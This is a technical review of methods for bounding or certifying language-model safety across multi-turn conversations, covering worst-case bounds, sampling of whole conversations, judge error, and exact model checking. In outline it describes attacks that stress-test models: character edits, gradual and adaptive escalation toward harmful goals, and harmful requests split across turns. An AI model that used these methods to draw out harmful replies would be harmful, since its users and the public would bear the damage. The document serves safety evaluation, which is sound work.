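Liu and colleagues construct a conversation without memory to show that no general method can improve on pᵏ. In every turn, the system draws a new number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the turn is safe if the number is at most p. The attacker's message has no effect and the turns are independent, so the probability that all k turns are safe is exactly pᵏ.

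Any method that uses only p must also be sound for this system, so it can never guarantee a safety probability above pᵏ. Most real conversations are probably safer than this, because an attacker needs time to reach the states where the model is weakest. But a better bound has to use information about where those states are and how hard they are to reach.

The paper says the result rules out bounds that shrink more slowly than exponentially unless one assumes some structure. Its own improved bounds still shrink exponentially and can only slow the exponential rate.

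### Splitting conversations into modes

The first kind of structure divides the states into regions, or modes. A mode might correspond to small talk or to questions about chemistry, although Liu and colleagues find their modes by automatic clustering and don't claim that the modes have such meanings.

Each mode gets a number, the lowest probability that a turn ends safely and in the same mode. Each possible switch between modes also gets one, the lowest probability of a safe turn among the states and messages that can cause the switch. Multiplying these numbers along a conversation's path gives a bound for that path, and the lowest product over all possible paths is a bound for the conversation. (If modes overlap, the paper divides by the largest number of modes that share a state. Its main experiments have no overlap.)

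In the paper's example, a 20-turn conversation has three switches between modes. Each turn within a mode has a safety probability of 0.98 and each switch has one of 0.7, so the bound is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243. With p = 0.9, the product bound is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122, about half as large.

Four modes allow about 10¹² paths of 20 turns, but dynamic programming finds the worst one without listing them. For each mode, the algorithm stores the lowest product of per-turn safety probabilities among paths that end there after t turns. It then extends these paths by one turn, either staying in the same mode or switching, and again keeps the lowest product for each. With M modes and k turns, this takes on the order of M²k steps, or 320 for four modes and 20 turns.

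The printed algorithm mistakenly assigns a starting value of 0 to every mode in which the conversation cannot begin. It then takes minimums, so the zeros persist and the final product is always 0. The starting value for those modes should be infinity, so that the minimum ignores them. The reported bounds are above 0, so the code that produced them cannot contain this mistake.

### When the worst path stays in one mode

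An attacker can stay in the weakest mode, which limits the gain from the division. The following argument is not in the paper.

Some state and message produce the lowest per-turn safety probability, p. That turn belongs to either a mode or a switch, whose per-turn bound is therefore at most p. If it belongs to a mode and the conversation starts there, the attacker can stay for all k turns, so the mode bound is at most pᵏ, which is no better than the product. If the attacker needs t switches to reach that mode, the mode bound is at most pᵏ⁻ᵗ, so it improves on the product by at most a factor of 1/pᵗ, regardless of the conversation's length.

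For example, suppose ordinary questions have a safety probability of 0.99, chemistry questions 0.90 and switches between the two 0.95, and the conversation starts with ordinary questions. The worst path switches to chemistry at once and stays there. After five turns the bound is 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for the product. After twenty turns the figures are 0.128 and 0.122, which are in the same ratio.

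The gain can grow with the length of the conversation only if the attacker cannot keep using the weakest step. The 20-turn example prevents this by allowing only three switches, but its numbers are inconsistent. Switch safety is defined over some of the states and messages that p covers, so it cannot be lower than p. If switches have a safety of 0.7, then p is at most 0.7, and the product bound is at most 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, not 0.122.

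The mode bound of 0.243 is then about 300 times better, but only because switches are limited. An attacker who can change the subject every turn reduces it to 0.0008 as well. A developer could enforce the limit by ending the conversation before a fourth switch, if the software can recognise every switch. The certificate would then depend on a system rule rather than an assumption about how users behave.

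### Safety persistence

The second kind of structure uses the safety margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. Liu and colleagues prove that all k turns are then safe with probability at least βᵏ. They describe this as an improvement on pᵏ whenever β is greater than p.

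But β can never be greater than p. A turn that is safe and keeps the margin is also a safe turn, so for every state s and message u,

β ≤ P(safe and margin kept | s, u) ≤ P(safe | s, u).

The lowest value of the right-hand side is p, so β ≤ p and βᵏ ≤ pᵏ. The persistence bound is therefore valid but never better than the product. The paper does not include this check or the next one, on the combined bound.

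Several of the paper's illustrations pair values that cannot occur together. In one, the paper sets β = 0.98 and p = 0.9 and concludes that persistence allows five turns at 90% safety instead of one. In the experiment on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, β is estimated at 0.79 and p at 0.78. The estimate of β uses only 100 samples per mode, so it could normally be off by several percentage points, and sampling error could easily have put it above p.

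The bound also makes no use of the margin beyond requiring the model to keep it. A margin could improve the bound if turns far from the unsafe region are safer than turns close to it. One could treat bands of similar margin as modes. If a single turn could move the conversation by only one band, the attacker would need several turns to reach the weakest band, and the bound would gain a factor for each of those turns. But it is hard to prove that no single message can move the conversation by several bands, since one sentence can change the subject completely.

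Liu and colleagues derive persistence from assumptions about how far a turn can move the state. They say this derivation gives β = 0 in many practical settings, so they estimate β by sampling in their experiments.

### The combined bound

The figures the paper reports as certified come from a formula that combines modes with persistence. For each path, the formula divides the number for each turn within a mode by β, then multiplies the results together with the switch numbers and βᵏ. The bound is the lowest product over all paths.

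A path with τ switches has k − τ turns within a mode, so the formula divides by β exactly k − τ times. With no overlap between modes, the value for the path is therefore

βᵏ · (mode product) / βᵏ⁻ᵗᵃᵘ = β^τ · (mode product),

where the exponent "tau" is τ. Since β is at most 1, the combined value is never higher than the mode product. The two are equal only if the path has no switches or β is 1. The reported results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat show the opposite:

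| | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence alone | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Modes alone | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The appendix doesn't explain why the combined figures are higher. Its proof first multiplies by β only k − τ times, which gives exactly the mode bound. It then replaces this factor with the smaller βᵏ and calls the change a "conservative simplification". That change lowers the bound, so it can't explain the higher figures. The main text says only that the formula exploits both kinds of structure. From the same estimates, the theory supports a figure of at most 0.34 at five turns.

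### Results for six models

Liu and colleagues tested six models released in 2023 and 2024, with four modes, 100 samples per mode and up to five character edits per message. The table compares the product bound, the combined bound that they report as certified, and the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under gradually escalating requests:

| | Product, 5 turns | Combined, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Product, 10 turns | Combined, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
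|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |

For LLaMA-2-7B, the combined bound falls to 0.05 at 15 turns and 0.02 at 20. At five turns, it is 0.49 with a limit of three edits per message and 0.24 with a limit of seven. The bound is also lower with more modes, at 0.39 for two and 0.25 for eight.

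Even if these guarantees hold, they are weak, since the best model's bound allows a 45% chance of at least one unsafe reply within five turns. The paper reports the bound from modes alone for only one model, LLaMA-2-7B, so for the other five the product is the only reported bound that doesn't depend on the combined formula.

Measured safety was higher than the combined bound in every case, which the paper presents as confirmation that the bounds hold. This is a weak test because a stronger attack might have lowered measured safety. The paper used random edits and escalation from fixed templates, which it describes as weaker than attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

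Passing this test by falling below the measured safety does not establish that a number is a valid bound. For comparison, the paper includes a product that uses the best per-turn safety instead of the worst, and labels it as not a valid bound. At ten turns, this product is also below the measured safety of all four open models, for example 0.35 against 38% for LLaMA-2-7B.

### Averages in place of worst cases

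The theory requires the lowest safety probability over every state in a mode and every permitted message. The experiments estimate it with an average, the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts. Liu and colleagues set β to the lower end of a confidence interval, but this accounts only for random error in the average and doesn't give the minimum.

Suppose that one permitted message in a hundred always produces a harmful reply. A random sample of 100 messages contains none of these 37% of the time, and the average safety estimate from such samples is 0.99. An attacker who knows one of the harmful messages succeeds every time, so the worst-case safety is zero. Five character substitutions in a 50-character request, with 94 alternatives for each character, give the attacker about 10¹⁶ versions to try.

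The reported figures are therefore estimates, not certificates, whichever formula combines them. Even if averages were enough, the sample size would limit the bound. If all 100 replies were safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on average safety would be 0.970, which gives 0.74 over ten turns.

Randomized smoothing can turn an average safety probability into a worst-case bound, but only if the deployed model reads randomized messages and the certificate includes a calculation like the knapsack. Liu and colleagues describe their sampling as smoothing but skip that calculation. Including it would make their bounds far lower. Under the masking formula, guaranteeing 95% safety per turn against five substituted characters requires β⁵ ≥ 0.95. The system would therefore have to hide about 99% of the characters, leaving the model too little text to hold a conversation.

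The modes are another weak point. The theory requires them to cover every safe state, but the experiments build them by clustering 500 ordinary conversations and drawing each mode's boundary so that a tenth of its cluster falls outside. Some ordinary conversations therefore probably belong to no mode, and adversarial ones may be even less well covered. The paper acknowledges that its modes may miss the states an attacker would reach.

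Whether a response counts as safe also depends on the software that checks it. The default check looks for standard refusals and a list of dangerous keywords, so it can miss harmful text that contains neither. Replacing it with a neural classifier changed the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2-7B from 0.36 to 0.33.

### Requests outside the edit limit

Five character edits cover typing errors and small disguises, but rewriting a sentence usually changes dozens of characters, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply to rephrased requests. Liu and colleagues state that it also doesn't apply to conversations that escalate gradually, in which each message is a new text. In the tests, escalation lowered measured safety by 8 to 12 percentage points compared with random edits.

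The framework would work with a broader measure of distance, such as similarity of meaning, if someone could certify single turns under it. The knapsack certificates don't provide such a certificate. Chen, Wei and colleagues cover substituted tokens but not inserted or deleted ones, and they exclude attacks that use very long prompts.

One could also certify a detector that reads each message separately. Its certificates wouldn't depend on the conversation's history, so there would be no need to find the worst state, and the small error probabilities could be added up over the turns. But such a detector would miss a harmful request spread over several harmless-looking messages, and catching those requests is the main reason to study whole conversations.

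Random samples can support a weaker claim about the average failure rate over a stated distribution of conversations. This claim does not require a worst-case bound over states, and the distribution can include rephrased and escalating requests.

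## Bounding risk by sampling whole conversations

A developer who gives up on bounding the worst case can ask more simply how often a conversation drawn at random from a stated distribution goes wrong. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues answer this question with a method called C3LLM in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025), which they presented at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference. Each conversation is one trial, which fails if any reply is harmful. Liu and colleagues instead aim to bound safety against the worst permitted attacker.

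Sampling whole conversations takes as many replies as sampling single replies, but only the whole-conversation bound is valid when turns depend on one another. If 100 sampled ten-turn conversations are all safe, a random ten-turn conversation is safe with probability at least 0.970, at 95% confidence. Sampling 1,000 single replies, all safe, and raising the resulting bound to the tenth power gives the same 0.970.

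### How C3LLM draws a conversation

Wang and colleagues took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write milder related questions and kept 100. They then linked two questions in a graph if their score on a standard measure of text similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8, meaning they were similar but not nearly identical in meaning.

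A conversation consists of five different questions, and the distribution determines how the software picks them. The random version ignores links between questions and adds jailbreak text to each question with a probability of 20%. The path version chooses the last question first, then works backwards through linked questions. In one variant of the path version, the last question must be close to the harmful goal.

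The adaptive version also follows links, but it weights the possible next questions according to the model's last response. If the model answers, this version gives 2.5 times as much weight to questions at least as close to the goal as the current one. If the model refuses, it favours questions further from the goal.

A hundred questions allow about nine billion ordered sequences of five, so the method tests 50 sequences for each specification, which combines one goal with one distribution. GPT-4o judges whether each reply reveals the harmful information.

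### What 50 conversations can establish

The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a range for the true failure rate based on the number of failures observed. Its upper limit is the rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. In repeated experiments, at least 95% of these intervals contain the true rate.

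With no failures the calculation is short. If the true rate is q, then n conversations all go well with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.025^(1/n),

the formula that Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also use. For 50 conversations it is 7.1%. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side and replace 0.025 with 0.05:

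| Conversations, all safe | Upper limit, two-sided | Upper limit, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.74% | 0.60% |
| 5,000 | 0.074% | 0.060% |
| 30,000 | 0.012% | 0.010% |

Certifying a risk below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or 36,900 with the two-sided interval. The formula doesn't include conversation length or vocabulary size, so longer conversations don't require a larger sample, though they take more compute to run and may fail more often.

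One failure among the 30,000 conversations would push the limit above the target. A developer can allow for one failure by planning for about 47,000 conversations from the start. Adding conversations until the limit falls below the target would invalidate the usual confidence intervals, which assume a sample size fixed in advance.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem because its intervals remain valid however often someone checks them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 evaluations and checked the results after each of 3,000 runs. Ordinary intervals based on a normal approximation contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations. Their confidence sequence did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

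### Results for six models

Wang and colleagues tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 cybercrime goals:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with jailbreaks | 0.721–0.935 | 0.652–0.892 | 0.374–0.663 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.000–0.071 |
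| Path | 0.472–0.753 | 0.403–0.691 | 0.264–0.548 | 0.229–0.508 | 0.123–0.371 | 0.001–0.106 |
| Path ending near the goal | 0.543–0.813 | 0.533–0.805 | 0.432–0.718 | 0.309–0.597 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.001–0.106 |
| Adaptive | 0.543–0.813 | 0.565–0.830 | 0.393–0.682 | 0.318–0.607 | 0.195–0.467 | 0.000–0.071 |

On the chemical and biological goals, Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 0.001 to 0.106 under all four distributions, which corresponds to one failure in 50. The highest DeepSeek-R1 figures correspond to 42 or 43 failures in 50. Nova Premier did well largely because its built-in filters block much unsafe content.

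These medians summarise many certificates and are not certificates themselves. Each model has 272 separate intervals, and at 95% confidence we should expect up to about 14 of them to miss the true rate.

The intervals are also wide. Wang and colleagues chose to sample 50 conversations because the width seemed to stabilise there, but at a failure rate of one half, doubling the sample to 100 would narrow the interval from 29 percentage points to 20.

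In a test of conversations with one to nine questions, the measured risk rose with length for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude but changed little for gpt-oss and Mistral.

### Comparison with single-turn testing

Wang and colleagues also sent each of the 100 questions by itself and recorded the share that produced a harmful reply. The certified lower limit exceeded this share by more than five percentage points in 157 of the 160 cybercrime specifications for DeepSeek-R1 and in 95 for Claude Sonnet 4. Models sometimes refused a question by itself but answered it after other questions, and earlier turns could also make an answer more specific.

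Part of the gap, however, arises because a five-question conversation has more chances to fail than a single question. If each question had an independent 10% chance of producing a harmful reply, 41% of five-question conversations would contain at least one, even if context made no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not directly comparable.

The other baseline, 20 fixed conversations of five questions each, gives the model the same number of chances to fail. The certified lower limit exceeded that baseline by the same margin in only 22 of the 160 specifications for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for Claude. The test is still demanding, because with 50 samples the lower limit can be 15 points below the observed rate. These results support the claim that fixed conversations can understate risk, but for far fewer specifications than the single-turn comparison did.

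### Failures too rare to see

If one conversation in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 50 contains none of these conversations 95% of the time. The certificate is still correct, because its upper limit of 7% is above the true risk of 0.1%, but it doesn't show that such failures occur. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 1,000 of them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that repeated sampling can reveal harmful behavior that a single reply per request misses. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B,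 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Judge errors could inflate the larger figures. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one reply in a set of 10,000 safe ones.

To use fewer samples, Angell and colleagues draw replies from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then weight each reply to undo the alteration. If the altered model produces a reply 100 times as often as the original, that reply counts as a hundredth of a reply. This method, importance sampling, can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It doesn't provide a certificate, because the altered model may rarely produce some of the original's harmful replies. Nazeri and colleagues avoid sampling error in their lower bounds by adding up the computed probabilities of harmful replies to a single prompt.

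In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare failures in stages. They test random prompts, keep those with the worst replies, and look for variations of them that produce replies at least as bad. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, three stages find events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Their method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models write extremely long replies, one of the behaviours they studied. This method also gives estimates, and it has not been applied to conversations.

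### When users differ from the distribution

A certificate covers only the distribution that produced the sample. In the cybercrime results, the median upper limit for Claude Sonnet 4 is 0.205 with random questions and 0.467 with adaptive ones, even though the goals are the same. Eshra and colleagues also found that their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warn against reading these estimates as failure rates in actual use.

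A guarantee can carry over to real users if their conversations are similar enough to the test conversations. If no conversation is more than three times as likely among real users as in the test, the real failure rate is at most three times the certified limit, so a 7% limit becomes 21%. But C3LLM draws from a fixed list of questions, while real users write their own. Most real conversations have no chance of appearing in the test, so no such multiple exists.

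An attacker is a more extreme case, because they need only one sequence that works. Among nine billion equally likely sequences, a 7% failure rate would allow over 600 million that always fail. Wang and colleagues describe an interval of 0.4 to 0.6 as showing that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause harm. That follows only if all sequences are equally likely, which they aren't under the path and adaptive distributions.

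### When the judge is wrong

Wang and colleagues' intervals treat the judge's verdicts as correct. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true failure rate and the rate a judge reports:

reported rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true rate.

Suppose a judge detects half of the harmful conversations and never raises a false alarm. If it flags none of 50 conversations, the upper limit on the reported rate is 7.1%, but the limit on the true rate is 14.2%.

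False alarms accumulate over a conversation, so they matter more in longer conversations even though the sample size doesn't depend on length. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, independently of one another, it flags 9.6% of safe five-turn conversations. A perfectly safe model would then typically have about five of 50 conversations flagged as failures, which gives a "certified" lower limit of about 3% on its failure rate.

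*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that general language models used as judges missed many harmful replies, while a dedicated classifier flagged too many replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for false alarms can change which attack looks strongest.

Feng and colleagues correct for these errors by using a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's detection and false alarm rates. Their test requires a lower reported failure rate to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. The correction is difficult when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 1%, 100 randomly chosen human labels would include about one harmful example, which is too few to estimate the detection rate.

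A judge's accuracy can also change with the length of what it reads. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. These judges were assessing success rather than harm, but the result is a reason not to apply a correction measured on short conversations to long ones.

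Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of runs. Their method predicts the human label for every run from the judge's verdict, then adds the differences between the human labels and the predictions on the checked runs. It divides each difference by the run's chance of being checked, so a difference counts ten times if that chance was 10%. If the human labels are right, the estimate is correct on average even when the judge is poor. In a partly simulated benchmark of four agents, this method kept the bias below 0.003, while a single correction for all agents was off by as much as 0.245.

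### Certifying a pipeline of several steps

In a second design, from August 2026, Li starts with guarantees for individual steps and examines what they establish about a whole run. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tests the design on a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant.

Each step uses split conformal prediction to return a set of possible labels. To calibrate a step, Li takes examples with known answers, scores how unlikely the correct label is under the model, and picks a cutoff that about 95% of those labels meet. On new data, the set contains every label that meets the cutoff. If new data resemble the calibration data, the set omits the correct label at most 5% of the time, averaged over calibration samples.

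A run fails if either step misses the correct label. Adding the two error rates gives a limit of 10%, but this counts runs on which both steps fail twice. The exact rate is

first step's failure rate + second step's failure rate − rate at which both fail.

The alternative is to audit complete runs, count the failures and compute one Clopper-Pearson limit. Li compared the methods on two datasets with six open models:

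| Method | Average upper limit on a run's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Sum of the calibrated step limits | 0.100 |
| Direct audit, 109 or 397 runs | 0.124 |
| Direct audit, 1,376 or 3,500 runs | 0.086 |
| Separate audits of the steps and their overlap, larger samples | 0.099 |

The observed failure rate was 0.073, so a direct audit was worthwhile only with the larger samples. Even then, it put the upper bound below 0.100 in only seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the target, so halving the gap takes about four times as many runs.

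The limit given by the sum also holds on average over possible calibration samples, while the limit from a direct audit applies to the particular system that the developer will deploy. One combination failed in 10.6% of runs, which doesn't contradict the 10% guarantee because that guarantee is an average.

With three or more steps, the failure rates of individual steps and pairs of steps no longer determine the failure rate of the whole run. Li gives an example in which each of three steps fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time. The run could fail 73% of the time or 96%, depending on how often all three steps fail together. Auditing complete runs measures that rate directly.

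Subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum can even give a false guarantee. If three steps always fail on the same 10% of runs, the sum is 30% and the three overlaps also total 30%, so the calculated risk is zero. Li proves that the guarantee holds if the subtracted overlaps link the steps without forming a loop. In this example, that means subtracting two of the three overlaps, which gives the correct risk of 10%.

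*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects that standard sampling theory doesn't apply directly to agents, because each step depends on earlier ones. This is a problem for methods that treat steps as independent samples, but not for C3LLM or Li's direct audit, which sample separate complete runs, as long as no memory carries over between runs.

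Calibration can easily fail when the data change. Li calibrated the first step on one dataset and tested it on the other, and the label sets missed the correct answer every time, even where the model's top choice was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure without knowing the correct labels.

Changing the model also invalidates a sampled certificate, because the sample describes only the old model. For agents that use tools, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) estimates how likely each action is to move the system from one state to another, then bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps under any controller limited to permitted actions. A developer could therefore replace the language model without repeating the certification, provided that the next state depends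 only on the current state and the action.

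## Exact probabilities on a finite model of the outputs

Sampling leaves a margin of error because it covers only some of the replies a model could give. But a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so in principle one could add up the probabilities of all the bad replies and get an exact figure.

One can treat text generation as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Every partial text is a state, and adding a token moves the chain to a longer text. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens that can read at most K tokens at once is equivalent to a chain with about Tᴷ states. For example, a vocabulary of two tokens and a limit of three give 14 states. For GPT-3, they estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

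Some large chains are still easy to analyse because many histories lead to the same state. If the next token depended only on the last one, all texts ending in the same token would share a state. A neural model uses the whole text, so two different texts never share a state and the chain is a tree. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) compares the computation needed in each case to find the probability of a given token K steps ahead. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the computation grows as K·V² when only the last token matters and as Vᴷ⁻¹ for a neural model. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 steps, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ operations against about 10⁸⁹.

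### Writing the property in temporal logic

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a Markov chain has a stated property. The usual language for such properties is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the operator F means "eventually" and G means "always". If the tree stops after T tokens, P(F forbidden) is the probability that a forbidden word appears within T tokens, and P(G polite) is the probability that the text is polite at every step.

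Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to use the word "guaranteed" when a customer asks about a refund, and we check the first two tokens of the reply. The first token is "Within" with probability 0.60, "Usually" with 0.25, "Guaranteed" with 0.05 and something else with 0.10. After "Within", the likely tokens are "five" (0.80) and "seven" (0.15). After "Usually", they are "within" (0.70) and "guaranteed" (0.20).

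The checker works backwards from the ends of the tree. Among the listed tokens, the forbidden word follows "Within" with probability 0 and "Usually" with probability 0.20. The probability of reaching the forbidden word from the start is therefore 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. This is exact for the tree, but the model can also produce tokens that the tree leaves out.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

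In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build such trees automatically. At each step, their tool keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold or their number reaches a maximum. It assigns the remaining probability to an end state that stands for all other continuations. A separate program scores each text, for example by counting gendered words or comparing the text with a protected passage. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the property holds.

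The approach relies on a few tokens having most of the probability. On 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens in Google's Gemma models had more than 90% of the probability on average, while reaching that share took more tokens in Llama 2.

The table gives some of their results. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the share of probability that must remain in the tree at the end if the limit on the number of tokens never takes effect:

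| Property | Model | Share kept per step, maximum tokens | Length | States | Total time | Result | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text leans male | Mistral-7B | 80%, 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 | 33% |
| Text leans male | Gemma-2B | 80%, 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 | 33% |
| Matches a protected text | Gemma-7B | 90%, 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 2 minutes | 0.33 | 59% |
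| Matches a protected text | Gemma-2B | 90%, 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 2 minutes | 0.06 | 59% |
| Positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 90%, 5 | 4 | 185 | 11 seconds | 0.10 | 66% |
| Always easy to read | Gemma-2B | 60%, 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 1 minute | 0.0158 | 0.6% |

These texts are very short, and the work grows exponentially with length. Keeping three tokens per step gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, texts after 20 steps. At the speed of the Mistral run, a tree of that size would take about 20 years. Better software would be much faster, since adding up the probabilities takes only one multiplication and one addition per branch, but each further token would still triple the number of texts.

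Coverage shrinks as the tree gets deeper. If the tool keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of it remains after 20 steps. To keep 90% after 20 steps, it would have to keep about 99.5% at each one. If that took 30 tokens per step instead of three, the tree would have about 3.5 × 10²⁹ texts.

### From a cut tree to an interval

The discarded probability limits the error from cutting the tree. In the refund example, the first step discards 0.10. The second discards 0.05 of the probability after "Within" and 0.10 of the probability after "Usually", which adds 0.03 and 0.025, for a total of 0.155. If none of the discarded texts contains the forbidden word, the true probability is 0.10, and if all of them do, it is 0.255. The interval from 0.10 to 0.255 is therefore sound for the real model, without a confidence level.

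Gross and colleagues correctly describe their results as exact for the cut process, but they don't report these intervals. Gemma-7B's probability of matching the protected text is 0.33, well above Gemma-2B's 0.06. With up to 41% of the probability uncovered, the intervals are 0.33 to 0.74 and 0.06 to 0.47. They overlap, so the experiment doesn't prove that the larger model is more likely to reproduce the text. The intervals may be wider, because the limit of five tokens can stop the tool before it reaches 90%, or narrower, if the tool kept more than the minimum. A second query, for the probability of reaching the end states that hold the discarded texts, would show how much was left out.

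The paper suggests that a probability of zero for biased text would verify that the model shows no bias within the cut process. For the full model, a zero shows only that any biased text is among the discarded texts.

A partial tree can also prove that a harmful reply is possible when sampling finds none. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches by following patterns in the model's internal activations. If these patterns guide the search poorly, the lower bound is weaker but still true. For one prompt to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 1,000 generated tokens gave lower bounds between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 6 × 10⁻⁷, depending on the settings. Sampling gave upper limits of about 0.04 to 0.05, so the true probability remained very uncertain.

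### Exploring the likeliest texts first

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both ends of the interval. The program always extends the most probable unfinished text, and each extension takes one forward pass (one run of the network to get the next-token probabilities). It counts finished replies as safe or unsafe and treats everything else, including tokens it discards to save memory, as undecided. The width of the interval is the undecided probability, which can only shrink, so one can stop at any time, as with the solver bound of an integer program.

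They prove that no other order of exploration needs fewer forward passes to process every text whose probability is above a given tolerance. They tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Most prompts included instructions meant to provoke a violation. They called a prompt risky if the model violates the rule in more than 10% of its replies.

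On toxic language, the method certified 281 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 52 for a method that samples replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The first method also used about a quarter as many forward passes, because repeated samples add nothing to the sampling method's total.

The cost depends on how varied the replies are. When the model had to complete an email address, an average of 19 forward passes and 3.5 seconds were enough. Checking generated code for security flaws took about 1,140 passes and just over two minutes. For this second task, the results for Qwen3-4B at three tolerances were:

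| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average width of the interval | Undecided prompts, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 99 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to six times as many passes and removes little more than a third of the remaining width. Certifying safety can be especially hard because a model can refuse in many different words. In a test of a reasoning model, the program checked answers that followed 301 chains of reasoning in which the model had decided to refuse. It certified only one as safe. Most stayed undecided because each wording of the refusal was too improbable to explore.

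The gap nearly disappears if the deployed model uses only the most likely tokens. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before picking one and rescale the probabilities of the rest, so the discarded texts have a probability of zero in the real system too. With a common setting that keeps at most 20 tokens and makes the choice less random, the average width for Qwen3-4B on the code task fell to 0.011 after 305 passes, and only nine prompts stayed undecided. If the model always picks the most likely token, there is only one reply to check. These certificates cover only one setting, which anyone who can download the model can change.

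### Trees for whole conversations

These experiments check only single replies. If the user's messages are scripted, the same tree could continue through a conversation, with the next message added after each finished reply. But the undecided share grows with each turn, so if 85% of the probability is decided in each turn, only 61% is decided after three. The third turn also needs a separate tree for every pair of earlier replies.

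If an attacker chooses the messages, the chain becomes a Markov decision process, and the checker uses the worst message at each of the attacker's turns. Five character edits can turn a short request into roughly 10¹⁶ versions, each of which would start its own tree of replies.

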